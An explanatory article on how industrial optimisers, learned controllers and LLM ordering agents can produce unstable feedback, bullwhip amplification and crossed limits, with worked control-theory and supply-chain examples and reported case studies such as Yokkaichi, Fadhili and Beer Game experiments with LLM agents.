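# Unstable feedback and crossed safety limits when AI runs supply chains and energy systems

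## Where optimisers sit in plants, grids and supply chains

An optimiser is software that repeatedly chooses the action it predicts will best meet a stated objective, which is to raise or lower a quantity such as energy use or the cost of holding stock. Companies use optimisers to run chemical plants and cooling systems, schedule electricity and decide how much stock goes where. In a growing number of cases, nobody approves the individual actions. An optimiser can do damage while pursuing exactly the objective its owners gave it, even with no attacker and no fault in its code.

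ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber, runs an optimiser at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column there separates butadiene, the raw material for the rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Product quality suffers if the liquid level in the column fluctuates, and the plant wastes money if the column uses more steam than it needs. The level and the steam use both depend on two valves. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by Yokogawa, which supplied the new controller, staff recount that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional control. Operators therefore set them by hand, allowing for the weather and stepping in at every disturbance. In January 2022 the plant handed both valves to a controller that had learned the task in simulation. It ran for 35 days, stopped for scheduled maintenance and resumed in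 April. Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials jointly announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of operation, and that operators no longer had to enter valve positions.

Software in this position can go wrong in three ways. Its corrections can overshoot, with each one leaving the level further off for the next to correct. Its objective can reward the wrong thing, so that a controller scored only on steam use would score well even if the column's product couldn't be sold. It can also push equipment past a safe limit if its prediction is slightly off, because the cheapest operating point is often close to such a limit. These problems can combine, since a growing swing eventually reaches the nearest limit. The two companies reported no problems during the Yokkaichi trial.

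### The layers of control

The lowest layer of industrial control consists of device loops, each with one sensor, one controller and one valve or motor. The controller receives a setpoint, meaning a target value such as a water temperature, compares it with the sensor's reading and moves the valve to shrink the gap. Most of these controllers are of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) type. If $e$ is the gap between setpoint and reading, the output is

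$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

so the controller responds to the present gap, to the gap accumulated so far and to the speed at which the gap is changing. Engineers tune the three constants loop by loop. A PID loop typically acts every second or faster and takes no account of the loop next to it.

Supervisory control sits above that. In a large plant it runs on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers and operators' screens that manages many loops, raises alarms and lets staff change setpoints. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which adjusts several setpoints together because, for example, sending more steam to a column changes its pressure and liquid level as well as its temperature. Above this, economic optimisation recalculates the most profitable setpoints every few minutes or hours, using current prices for fuel, feedstock and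 product.

The safety instrumented system is separate from the optimiser and the rest of the control system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it shuts the process down when a measurement reaches a limit, whatever the optimiser is doing.

Grids and supply chains have a similar arrangement, though the fit is loose in places.

| Role | Process plant | Electricity grid | Supply chain |
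|---|---|---|---|
| Local correction | PID loop on one valve | Governor on one generator | Reorder rule for one item |
| Coordination | DCS and APC | Control centre balancing the network | Demand forecast that feeds the stock targets |
| Economic choice | Optimisation of a unit or site | Market or generation schedule | Choice of suppliers, prices and stock levels |
| Outer limit | Safety instrumented system | Protective relays | Purchasing limit |

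A reorder rule works like a device loop, but it controls stock instead of steam. It compares the stock on hand or on the way with a target and orders the difference, so a shop with a target of 100 units, 60 on the shelf and 25 on the way orders 15. The forecast adjusts the target, and a purchasing limit caps what the rule may spend or order. That cap is by far the weakest entry in the bottom row of the table, because it can be part of the same program that calculates the order, where a bad data feed can corrupt both. A safety instrumented system, by contrast, does not share sensors with the controller it guards against.

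The level at which an optimiser acts determines how many layers of control lie between its mistakes and the equipment. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, who all work for Yokogawa or a subsidiary, described the Yokogawa product in *Smart control, real impact* (2025) as a separate station at "Level 2.5/3", where Level 1 is device loops, Level 2 is supervisory control and Level 3 is site-wide operations. The station exchanges data with the DCS below it. Many optimisers at that level only send setpoints, which a PID loop then works to reach. At Yokkaichi the software chooses the valve positions itself, so a mistaken value reaches the valve without passing through a setpoint-tracking loop.

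### Who approves the action

An advisory optimiser proposes a value and leaves a person to enter it. Under supervised automatic control, the software enters the value itself while an operator watches, ready to take over. Under unattended control, nobody watches the individual changes, and people learn of problems from an alarm or a report. Supervised and unattended control can use identical wiring.

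The Yokkaichi controller moved along this scale. At first it produced valve positions, which operators typed into the DCS. A member of the production team told Yokogawa that during the 35 days of automatic operation that followed, he took several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since become comfortable leaving it alone. He and his colleagues said the team was never worried, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can always switch the AI off and return to normal DCS operation. That makes the DCS the fallback controller, the simpler rule-based control that takes over when the optimiser is off. But the DCS had never managed to run these two valves automatically, so after a fallback someone would presumably have to work them by hand again, and would need to have kept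 the skill to do it.

The word "autonomous" in a company announcement is not enough to establish which level is meant. Yokogawa, for example, defines autonomous control AI as AI that independently works out the best way to control a process and copes "to a certain extent" with situations it has not met before. The definition does not cover whether people are present.

In supply chains, the same question is which orders need a signature. In the Fuqua School of Business's *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt*, Jeannette Song, a professor of operations at Duke University, described a shift from fixed rules, such as "reorder when stock falls below a target", to systems that revise their forecasts and decisions as data arrive, and now to agents that carry out the decisions with little human involvement. She expects people to move towards supervising and handling exceptions, and she warned that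 opaque models become a serious problem when a company has to intervene quickly.

### Three kinds of optimiser

Model predictive control is the established method, and the usual engine inside APC. It relies on an explicit model of how the process responds. At each step the controller simulates the next $N$ steps, searches for the sequence of moves with the lowest predicted cost, carries out only the first move, takes a new measurement and starts again. A typical cost is

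$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_{t+i} - r)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} (\Delta u_{t+i})^2$$

where $y$ is the predicted reading, $r$ the setpoint, $\Delta u$ the change in the valve and $\lambda$ a penalty on abrupt moves. Engineers can write constraints straight into the search, that is, conditions the action or its result must meet. A hard constraint may never be broken; breaking a soft one only costs points. All of this is only as good as the model, and models take work. Donepudi and colleagues put a typical APC project at seven to eight months, much of it spent nudging valves on the live plant and recording what happens. They are selling the alternative, but the complaint is a familiar one.

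Reinforcement learning trains a controller by reward, from its own or recorded actions. Training adjusts a policy, a function from sensor readings to actions, so as to maximise the expected total

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The heavy computation happens in advance, and the finished policy answers almost at once. Trial and error on a real column would be expensive and dangerous, so training normally takes place in a simulator. For Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), the company builds one from about two years of plant records, and in simulation the algorithm reached stable control of processes such as distillation after roughly 30 rounds of learning. Any error in the simulator can pass into the policy.

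Limits are harder to impose on a learned policy than on a predictive controller. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) observed that it is easy to bound an action, such as a generator's output, but difficult to guarantee that the resulting voltages and line flows stay within bounds, because the grid responds nonlinearly. Conventional reinforcement learning has no effective way to guarantee this, so the designer penalises violations instead, which is a soft constraint.

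The newest kind is the LLM agent, a large language model that reads the state of a system and issues decisions or commands. Its objective is a written instruction, not a formula it must provably minimise, and the same instruction can produce different decisions on different runs. In heavy industry, the products so far tend to give advice. On 1 December 2026, the automation company Emerson announced agents that help engineers with process simulations and help refinery planners draw up plans and choose crude oil (release carried by Processing Magazine, *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities*, 2026). A user directs the tasks and judges the results.

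### Feedback, loop gain and delay

All three kinds act inside a feedback loop, where each action changes the system and that change becomes input to the next action. Whether the loop settles depends on how strongly the controller corrects and how old its information is.

Take a controller that looks at a deviation $x$ from target and subtracts $k$ times the reading. With no delay,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_t = (1-k)\,x_t$$

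The factor $1-k$ is the loop gain, the number by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation. If $k = 1.2$, the controller overcorrects by a fifth. The loop gain is then −0.2, and a deviation of 10 becomes −2, then 0.4, then −0.08. The overcorrection hardly matters here because deviations die out whenever the loop gain is between −1 and 1, that is, for any $k$ between 0 and 2. At $k = 2$ the deviation flips between 10 and −10 forever, and above 2 it grows.

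Now let the reading arrive one step late:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}$$

If $k$ stays at 1.2 and the deviation was also 10 at the previous reading, the sequence runs 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1. At the second step the true deviation is only −2, but the controller still uses the old reading of 10 and subtracts another 12. Later peaks reach about −25.5 and 33.3.

To find the value of $k$ at which swings start to grow, suppose each step multiplies the deviation by some number $z$. Substituting gives $z^2 = z - k$, whose two solutions multiply to $k$. When $k$ is between 0 and ¼, the deviation fades without swinging. When $k$ exceeds ¼, the solutions are a complex pair, each of size $\sqrt{k}$, and the deviation oscillates. The swings therefore shrink if $k$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. At $k = 1.2$ they grow by about 9.5% per step. One step of delay has cut the safe range of $k$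 from 0–2 to 0–1, and a second step would cut it to about 0–0.62.

A stable controller can become unstable without any change to its code if a sensor or data link slows down. In a supply chain, the delay is the lead time, the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods, which can last weeks.

Delay need not make a loop unstable if the controller keeps track of what it has already done. In the example, the controller could take the old reading and subtract the correction it sent after that reading was taken. This would give it the exact present deviation, and the loop would behave as if there were no delay. The shop did the same when it subtracted the 25 units already on the way and ordered 15 instead of 40. Predictive control does this through its model, and a learned policy can do it if its readings include past actions and its simulator had the right delays. Both methods depend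 on someone having estimated the delay correctly.

### What runs without step-by-step approval

The largest published step since Yokkaichi is at oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP agents were directly controlling the unit that uses amine, a solvent, to strip acid gases from natural gas. The companies first trained and tested the agents in a simulator, then extended their control section by section in three phases. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by around 5%. Manual intervention fell significantly but did not end. The plant's existing safety and interlock functions stayed in place beneath the agents, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. Running several agents on one unit is harder than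 running one, because each agent's moves disturb the others and add feedback loops that no single agent contains.

ENEOS, the parent group of the Yokkaichi plant's owner, also uses AI to run units at its Kawasaki refinery, with software it developed with the AI company Preferred Networks. ENEOS (2023) reported that the system had run a butadiene unit continuously since January 2023. A year later, the system began running a crude oil distillation unit, where it monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once, including during the difficult switch from one crude to another, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). The unit has as many as 930 sensors. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation.

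These figures come from the companies that sell or bought the systems, and companies seldom publicise controllers they have switched off. The 40% steam saving at Yokkaichi is relative to people working two valves by hand, on a column where conventional automation had already failed, so it is a poor guide to what the same software would save on a well-tuned unit. The continuous running is firmer evidence, since a plant would be unlikely to keep a controller on for years if it regularly upset production. Suppliers evidently expect more demand. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of the company's main plant control system, on sale from 19 November 2026, that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard.

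Learned controllers have made less progress on power grids. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) describes proposed uses ranging from frequency regulation to demand management, but Su and colleagues found that work on grids is overwhelmingly done in simulation. Live trials are mainly in lower-risk settings such as building energy management, which data-centre cooling closely resembles. The automation that does act on grids without waiting for approval is mostly older and simpler.

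Retailers are vaguer about what their software may do alone. Walmart (2025) described a system in Mexico City that detects overstocks and automatically reroutes the goods to stores that need them, and said it had saved more than $55 million. Because these transfers stay inside one company, a mistake leaves stock in the wrong store but sends no false signal to a supplier. Walmart (2025) was still considering which actions AI agents in general could take alone and where human approval remained essential. Bob Eddy, chief executive of the warehouse chain BJ's, said in TechTarget's *Vendors hawk everything AI; retailers take measured approach* (2026) that the company uses AI for store replenishment. He stressed how quickly it models stores of very different sizes but did not say whether a planner approves the result.

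AI use is at an earlier stage in buying from suppliers. According to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), retailers were just beginning to use AI to decide what to order or to negotiate for them, and the musical-instrument chain Guitar Center still communicated with its vendors through conventional purchase orders and shipping notices. The plain reorder rule, however, has placed orders automatically for decades and can produce growing swings without AI.

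## How ordering and pricing rules amplify small changes

If a shop reorders every week and keeps its stock target fixed, each order equals the past week's sales, so the supplier sees exactly what customers bought. But demand changes over time, so most ordering rules recalculate the target every week by multiplying a sales forecast by the lead time.

Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales as the average of the last five weeks and sets its target at two weeks of forecast sales. Sales have been steady at 100 units a week, and then customers buy 110 in one week. The forecast rises to 102, so the target rises from 200 to 204. The shop orders 114 units, 110 to replace what it sold and 4 to meet the higher target. An increase of 10 in sales has become an increase of 14 in orders. The supplier sees only the order, so if it uses the same rule, it treats the 114 as demand and orders 119.6 from the next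 company up. Two further stages raise the order to 127.4 and then 138.4. Five weeks after the increase, the unusual week drops out of the shop's average, the target falls back to 200 and the shop orders only 96. Its supplier then sees a drop in orders even though customers are still buying 100 units a week.

The bullwhip effect is this growth of order swings from the shop back towards the factory. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) traces the name to Procter & Gamble, whose managers were examining orders for Pampers. Babies used nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied only modestly, but distributors' orders varied much more, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied most.

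### How large the amplification is

For any forecasting method, a shop that sets its target this way orders last week's sales plus $L$ times the change in the forecast, where $L$ is the lead time. If the forecast is the average of the last $p$ weeks, the order $q$ depends on just two weeks of demand $D$:

$$q_t = \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)D_{t-1} - \frac{L}{p}\,D_{t-p-1}$$

When demand in one week is independent of demand in another, the variance of the order is the variance of demand times the sum of the two squared coefficients. That gives the result in Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, which the same four researchers also derive in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*:

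$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

With $L = 2$ and $p = 5$, the right-hand side is 2.12. $L$ includes the ordering period itself, so $L = 2$ means that goods ordered at the end of one week arrive at the start of the week after next. The two sides are equal if the target is a multiple of the forecast, as in the example. Many shops add a safety stock that they re-estimate from recent forecast errors, which makes orders vary more. The derivation assumes that the shop can return surplus stock for free, because the algebra requires that orders can be negative. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption makes little difference.

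If four companies in a row each forecast from the orders they receive, each multiplies the variance by at least 2.12. The variance at the top is then at least 2.12⁴, or about 20 times that of customer demand, so the typical swing is about 4.5 times as large. If every company instead forecasts from the same customer sales, each still has to adjust its own stock, but the adjustments add up instead of compounding. The formula then applies once, with the four lead times summed to 8, and gives a variance 9.3 times that of customer demand. In this example, sharing sales data therefore removes more than half of the variance at the top. According to Lee and colleagues, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple were already including such data sharing in their resellers' contracts in the 1990s.

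A longer average also helps. With $p = 20$ the factor per stage falls to 1.22, but the forecast responds much later to a real change in demand. Positively correlated demand, where one busy week tends to follow another, also lowers the factor. Having many shops does not help if they all use the same average and lead time, because the lower bound on amplification is the same for their combined orders as for a single shop's.

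The amplification also depends on the forecasting method. Exponential smoothing, a common method that gives recent weeks the most weight, produces a factor of 2.87 when tuned to be exactly as accurate as the five-week average. Chen and colleagues also showed that a shop that looks for a trend orders more erratically than one that doesn't, even when demand has no trend. These results were not derived for machine-learned forecasts, but the order still contains $L$ times the change in the forecast. A model that revises its forecast sharply every week will therefore pass those revisions up the chain, multiplied by the lead time. A company that picks its model on forecast accuracy alone will miss this effect.

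### Batches, discounts and shortages

Forecast updating and order batching are two of the four causes that Lee and colleagues identified. A shop that sells 25 units a week but orders once a month sends its supplier one order for 100 and then nothing for three weeks. Batching saves money because a full truck costs less per unit than a half-empty one, and fewer orders mean fewer invoices, which Procter & Gamble estimated cost $35 to $75 each to handle. The swings in the supplier's orders are largest when many customers run their planning software on the same day of the month.

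Price changes have a similar effect. When a manufacturer offers a temporary discount, distributors stock up and then stop buying until the extra stock is gone. Buying early saves them money whenever the discount exceeds the cost of storing the goods. For one leading soup brand, shipments to distributors varied far more than the shops' seasonal sales.

The remaining cause is rationing. If ten buyers want 100 units each and the manufacturer has only 500 to share out in proportion to orders, each gets 50. A buyer who expects this will order 200 instead. If all ten do it, each still gets 50, but the manufacturer sees orders for 2,000 units when real demand is 1,000. Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer and could not tell real orders from inflated ones. Many resellers cancelled once supply recovered, and the excess stock and unneeded capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

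Lee and colleagues argue that all of this can happen even when everyone orders sensibly, so companies should change prices, order costs and allocation rules instead of trying to correct the people who place the orders. The same argument applies to software, because an optimiser that minimises its owner's purchasing and storage costs would also fill trucks and buy ahead of need, probably more reliably than a busy manager. It would also inflate its orders in a shortage if its model included the allocation rule.

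### Forgetting what is already on order

People add a further error, which researchers have studied with the Beer Distribution Game, a teaching exercise from MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive, then decide how much to order from the next player up the chain, except that the factory decides how much to brew. Orders and deliveries both take time. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, each case owed to a customer costs $1 a week, and the team with the lowest total cost wins. Players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 on.

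*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a much-cited article in 1989, analysed 11 supply chain games with 44 players. Teams' costs were on average ten times what a simple ordering rule would have produced with the same information. Customer demand rose only once, by 4 cases, but factory orders rose by 28 on average, from 4 to a peak of 32. Stock went from shortage to glut in cycles of about 21 weeks.

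Sterman then fitted a rule to each player's orders:

$$O_t = \max\bigl(0,\; \hat{D}_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\,SL_t)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{D}_t$ is the demand the player expects, $S_t$ the stock in hand, $SL_t$ the goods on order and $S'$ the target. Each week the player tries to close a share $\alpha$ of any gap, giving weight $\beta$ to goods already ordered. The best value of $\beta$ was 1, but the players' average was 0.34. At $\beta = 0.34$, the shop that needed only 15 more units because 25 were on the way would count just 8.5 of the 25 and order 31.5.

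One factory player ordered 65% of the stock shortfall each week and ignored goods already on order. Beer took three weeks to brew, so this player ordered about two-thirds of the same shortfall three times before any of the beer arrived. Orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory player ordered 35% of the shortfall each week and counted goods on order in full. The distributor's orders swung more widely in this case, but the factory player's own orders swung about 15% less than the distributor's. Most players blamed the customers and, when asked to sketch what demand had been, drew large waves.

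The evidence supports both Sterman's account and that of Lee and colleagues, although Lee and colleagues present theirs as a contrast to his. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran the game with the usual operational causes removed and with every player knowing the distribution of demand, and the swings in orders still grew larger further up the chain. So human error is enough to produce the effect, and the formula shows that the effect can also arise without it.

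Overshoot and repeated swings have different causes, though. In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, Sterman (2015) simulated a manufacturer that counts all its unfinished goods when deciding how much production to start. When customer orders jump by 20%, the manufacturer increases production starts by more than 42% within about four weeks, then settles without oscillating. Some overshoot is unavoidable for a firm that wants to return its stock to the desired level, because stock runs down during the production delay and rises again only while production exceeds sales. The repeated swings between shortage and glut come from ignoring the delay. Software that reliably subtracts goods on order should avoid those swings but still overshoot, provided its records of those goods are right. Language-model agents may or may not do this subtraction, and researchers have begun to have them play the Beer Game.

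### Forecasts trained on their own results

In these examples, customers buy what they want whatever the forecast was. But recorded sales can depend on the forecast, because a shop can't sell more than it has in stock. If 120 people want an item and the shelf holds 100, the shop records only 100 sales.

A shop has weekly demand of 80, 100 or 120 units, each equally likely. Every few months it retrains its forecast on recent sales and stocks the average. If it starts with 100 units a week, it sells 80, 100 or 100, an average of 93.3, because it can't sell more than it stocks. It then stocks 93.3, sells 80, 93.3 or 93.3, and next time stocks 88.9. The stock level keeps falling towards 80, the lowest possible demand, although real demand still averages 100. This loop is stable by the loop-gain test, because each retraining multiplies the distance from 80 by two-thirds, so stock settles smoothly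 but at too low a level. The forecast also appears more accurate over time, because sales become easier to predict as they approach 80 every week.

The ratchet depends on how often the shelf runs empty. If the same shop stocked 20 units more than its forecast, its sales would reflect all the demand in the busiest weeks, and the forecast would climb back to 100 even after a bad start. Another remedy is to log every stockout and treat that week's sales as a minimum for demand.

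Airlines faced a related problem when setting aside seats for passengers who pay full fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analysed how wrong assumptions about customers can drive down full-fare sales, the number of protected seats and revenue. An earlier conference paper with the same title and authors, from 2004, worked through an example. A plane has 100 seats, with full-fare tickets priced at 1 and discount tickets at 0.7. On average, 50 people who will only buy a discount ticket arrive first. Then come 50 who would pay full fare but take the discount if they can get it, and finally 50 who will only buy full-fare tickets. The airline's model leaves out the second group.

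A standard rule protects seats for full-fare customers until the chance of selling one more at full fare falls to 70%, the ratio of the discount fare to the full fare. Under the airline's faulty model, the rule protects 70 seats, when the best number is 95. That error is tolerable, but retraining the model makes it far worse. Whenever discount seats are open, flexible customers buy them, so recorded full-fare sales fall. The software then lowers its estimate of full-fare demand and opens more discount seats. In ten simulated runs that began with all 100 seats protected, the number drifted down to the worst possible value over about 2,000 flights. A full plane earns the equivalent of 98.5 full fares if 95 passengers pay full fare, and 70 if everyone gets the discount.

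The sales records in this example were accurate, so collecting more of them would not have helped. Kleywegt and colleagues also show that the rule works when no customer is flexible, all discount buyers come first, and the airline observes every full-fare request, including those it turns away. Its records then don't depend on how many seats it protected. Machine-learning researchers study the general problem as performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast changes the data used to train the next one.

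### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

A feedback loop between prices can escalate much faster. In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and about $2.2 million.

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, watched the page and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

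$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

This loop had a gain above one, and prices grew without oscillating. At one round a day, they doubled about every three days. Eight rounds took bordeebook's copy from $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person intervened, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. From there, the same two rules would take about 51 rounds to return bordeebook's price to its peak.

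Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rivals. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, in which case it needed a margin to buy profnath's copy and resell it. Testing either program against a fixed rival price would not have revealed the problem, because the feedback loop existed only when both were running. Since profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, prices would climb if bordeebook's multiplier was above about 1.0017 and sink towards zero if it was below that. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb, but neither seems to have had one.

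Nobody is known to have bought the book at such a price, so the harm was slight. The case is useful mainly because its arithmetic is simple. Most price loops contain something that counteracts the change, such as customers who stop buying, but here there were no sales to lose. Electricity prices can also form loops when many devices respond to them at once.

### Why many industries smooth instead

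*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) found little evidence in US industry data that factories face far more volatile demand than shops, as they would if amplification were as strong everywhere as the formula suggests. Wholesalers amplified changes in demand, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Highly seasonal industries tended to smooth demand.

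Much of the disagreement is about how to treat seasonal variation. A toy maker builds up stock for Christmas from the summer on, so its production varies less than its sales. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, point out that 61 of the 75 industries in the earlier study amplify variability when seasonal variation is removed, compared with 39 when it is included. Industry totals can also hide amplification at single firms, since one firm's surge may coincide with another's lull. In Bray and Mendelson's own sample of 4,689 US companies from 1974 to 2008, about two-thirds had purchases that varied more than their sales. The average increase was modest, at 15.8% of demand variability, and it fell by a third from the first two decades to the rest of the period.

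*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* linked 5,494 US buyers and suppliers between 1976 and 2009 and found a much larger average increase in variability, 90% from one stage to the next. Both studies used quarterly accounts, in which a monthly order cycle or a two-week panic largely averages out, so they probably understate the weekly swings at a warehouse. They also predate machine-learning forecasts, so they don't show whether newer software makes the effect better or worse.

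In Bray and Mendelson's model, if having too much or too little stock is expensive compared with changing the rate of production, the cheapest policy is to chase demand, which amplifies changes by making orders vary more than sales. If changing production costs more, it is cheaper to keep production steady and let stock absorb the variation. Amplification is therefore most likely for goods that spoil or go out of date quickly and whose demand shifts without warning. It is least likely where demand changes are seasonal and the factory is costly to speed up or slow down.

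An ordering program applies the same trade-off only to the costs in its objective. A retailer's program normally counts the retailer's own stock and shortages, but not the supplier's overtime and idle machines. Unless the contract charges for erratic orders, or someone adds a penalty on abrupt changes, similar to the $\lambda$ term in predictive control, nothing in the objective favors smooth orders.

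## Language-model agents that place supply orders

Given the same stock, backlog and deliveries, a reorder rule always places the same order, but an LLM agent can order 8 cases in one run and 12 in the next. Its supplier cannot tell that difference from a change in demand.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech ran the fullest test of LLM agents that place supply orders, by having them play the Beer Game. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, their Harvard Business Review article, reported that systems built on recent models kept costs down and overcame the bullwhip effect, as long as managers carefully chose the model, its limits, its data and its prompt. The group's longer technical study from 2026 reported the variation between runs as well as the average, and those results are less reassuring.

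### Thirty runs of the same game

Four agents run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week an agent receives a text prompt that lists its stock, its backlog of unfilled orders, the order that has just come in, its last order, its last delivery, and the costs and delays. The agent replies with the number of cases it wants to order. Costs and customer demand are the same as in Sterman's game, with demand rising once, from four cases a week to eight. Each of three models, all released in 2025, played 30 games of 25 weeks, with nothing changed between games.

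| Model | Mean cost of the chain | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |

The agents were compared with more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who played in twelve teams in 2024 and 2025. The researchers reported that the students' average cost was 3,207 for a 20-week game and 6,739 for 25 weeks, although the six 25-week totals they listed and counted average 6,239. The agents' average cost was lower than the students' whichever 25-week figure is used. In the 20-week game, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and the small Qwen model's were 77% lower. With customer demand data and a spending limit added, the saving reached 80%.

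A few student teams did very badly, which raises the students' average cost and makes the agents look better by comparison. The median team spent 1,735 over 20 weeks, and seven of the eleven teams counted spent less than GPT-5 mini's average of 2,142. Over 25 weeks, four of the six did. Qwen-3 4B's result is much stronger, since its average cost roughly equals the best student team's.

The students also had the most expensive failures. Each of the two human averages leaves out one run that the group considered anomalous, and those runs cost 208,920 and 79,879. No agent came near those costs. Rare, expensive failures therefore aren't unique to AI, and a company staffed by these students would reduce them by switching to agents. But most companies employ more experienced planners or use a formula, and a simple formula would have done far better than the human teams in Sterman's games.

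A small session in which humans beat AI agents shows how much the choice of humans matters. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans* (Happily Labs, 2026) reported that four AI teams cost 2.6 times as much as two human teams, some of whose members had played before. The session charged twice as much for stock and backlog as the university game. At the university game's rates, its human teams would have cost about 900 over 32 weeks and its AI teams about 2,350, which is less than GPT-5 mini's average over 25 weeks. Its agents therefore did no worse than the ones that beat the students, but its human players did far better than the students.

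### How an odd order grows

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares different weeks of one run. The university group coined the term "agent bullwhip" for something that appears only when the same week is compared across runs. Let $q_{k,t}^{(r)}$ be the order that stage $k$ places in week $t$ of run $r$, with the stages numbered upwards from the retailer. The ratio

$$\Psi_k(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r\bigl(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}_r\bigl(q_{k-1,t}^{(r)}\bigr)}$$

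measures how much the differences between runs grow from one stage to the next. Agent bullwhip occurs when the ratio is above one, or when the variance at a single stage grows from week to week.

Suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. Both average 8, but the wholesaler's variance is 16 times the retailer's. In the group's runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 were almost the same in every run, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences between runs also grew as the game went on. An unusual order in week 6 leaves an unusual stock level in week 9, which the agent then reacts to.

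To separate this from ordinary demand swings, the group split the variance of an order into two parts, where $D$ is the pattern of customer demand:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \mathrm{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}[q \mid D]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid D)\bigr]$$

The first part, demand-driven variation, is what would remain if the agent always placed its average order for each demand pattern. The second, decision-driven variation, is what remains when demand is held fixed. Sharing sales data and smoothing forecasts mainly reduce the demand-driven part.

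All 30 runs had the same demand, so the differences between them came from the agents' decisions. The jump in demand from four cases to eight might still have triggered those differences, so the group ran the game again with customers buying four cases every week. Even without the jump, orders drifted apart between runs, only slightly at the retailer but much more upstream and in later weeks.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Each stage forecasts by exponential smoothing and orders up to a target, but the target contains a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Setting the target three cases too high adds three cases to this week's order and takes three off next week's, so each stage adds $2\sigma^2$ to the variance of its orders. Each stage also multiplies the variance arriving from below by at least $\Gamma$, the same factor by which it amplifies swings in demand. With equal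 errors at all four stages, the variance of the factory's orders is at least

$$2\sigma^2\,(1 + \Gamma + \Gamma^2 + \Gamma^3)$$

For the smoothed forecast in the previous section, $\Gamma$ was 2.87, so the variance of the factory's orders is at least about $71\sigma^2$. If the error at each stage is typically one case, the retailer's orders vary by about 1.4 cases and the factory's by at least 8.4. Very smooth forecasts would bring $\Gamma$ close to one, but the errors of the four stages would still add up to $8\sigma^2$. The group points out that LLM agents don't follow this formula, so it explains the pattern but doesn't predict its size.

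### Why a majority vote did not help

The group tried to make the agent's orders more consistent by asking for each order 10 times, then 100 times, and using the most common answer. Runs still differed about as much as before, and the extreme orders remained. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

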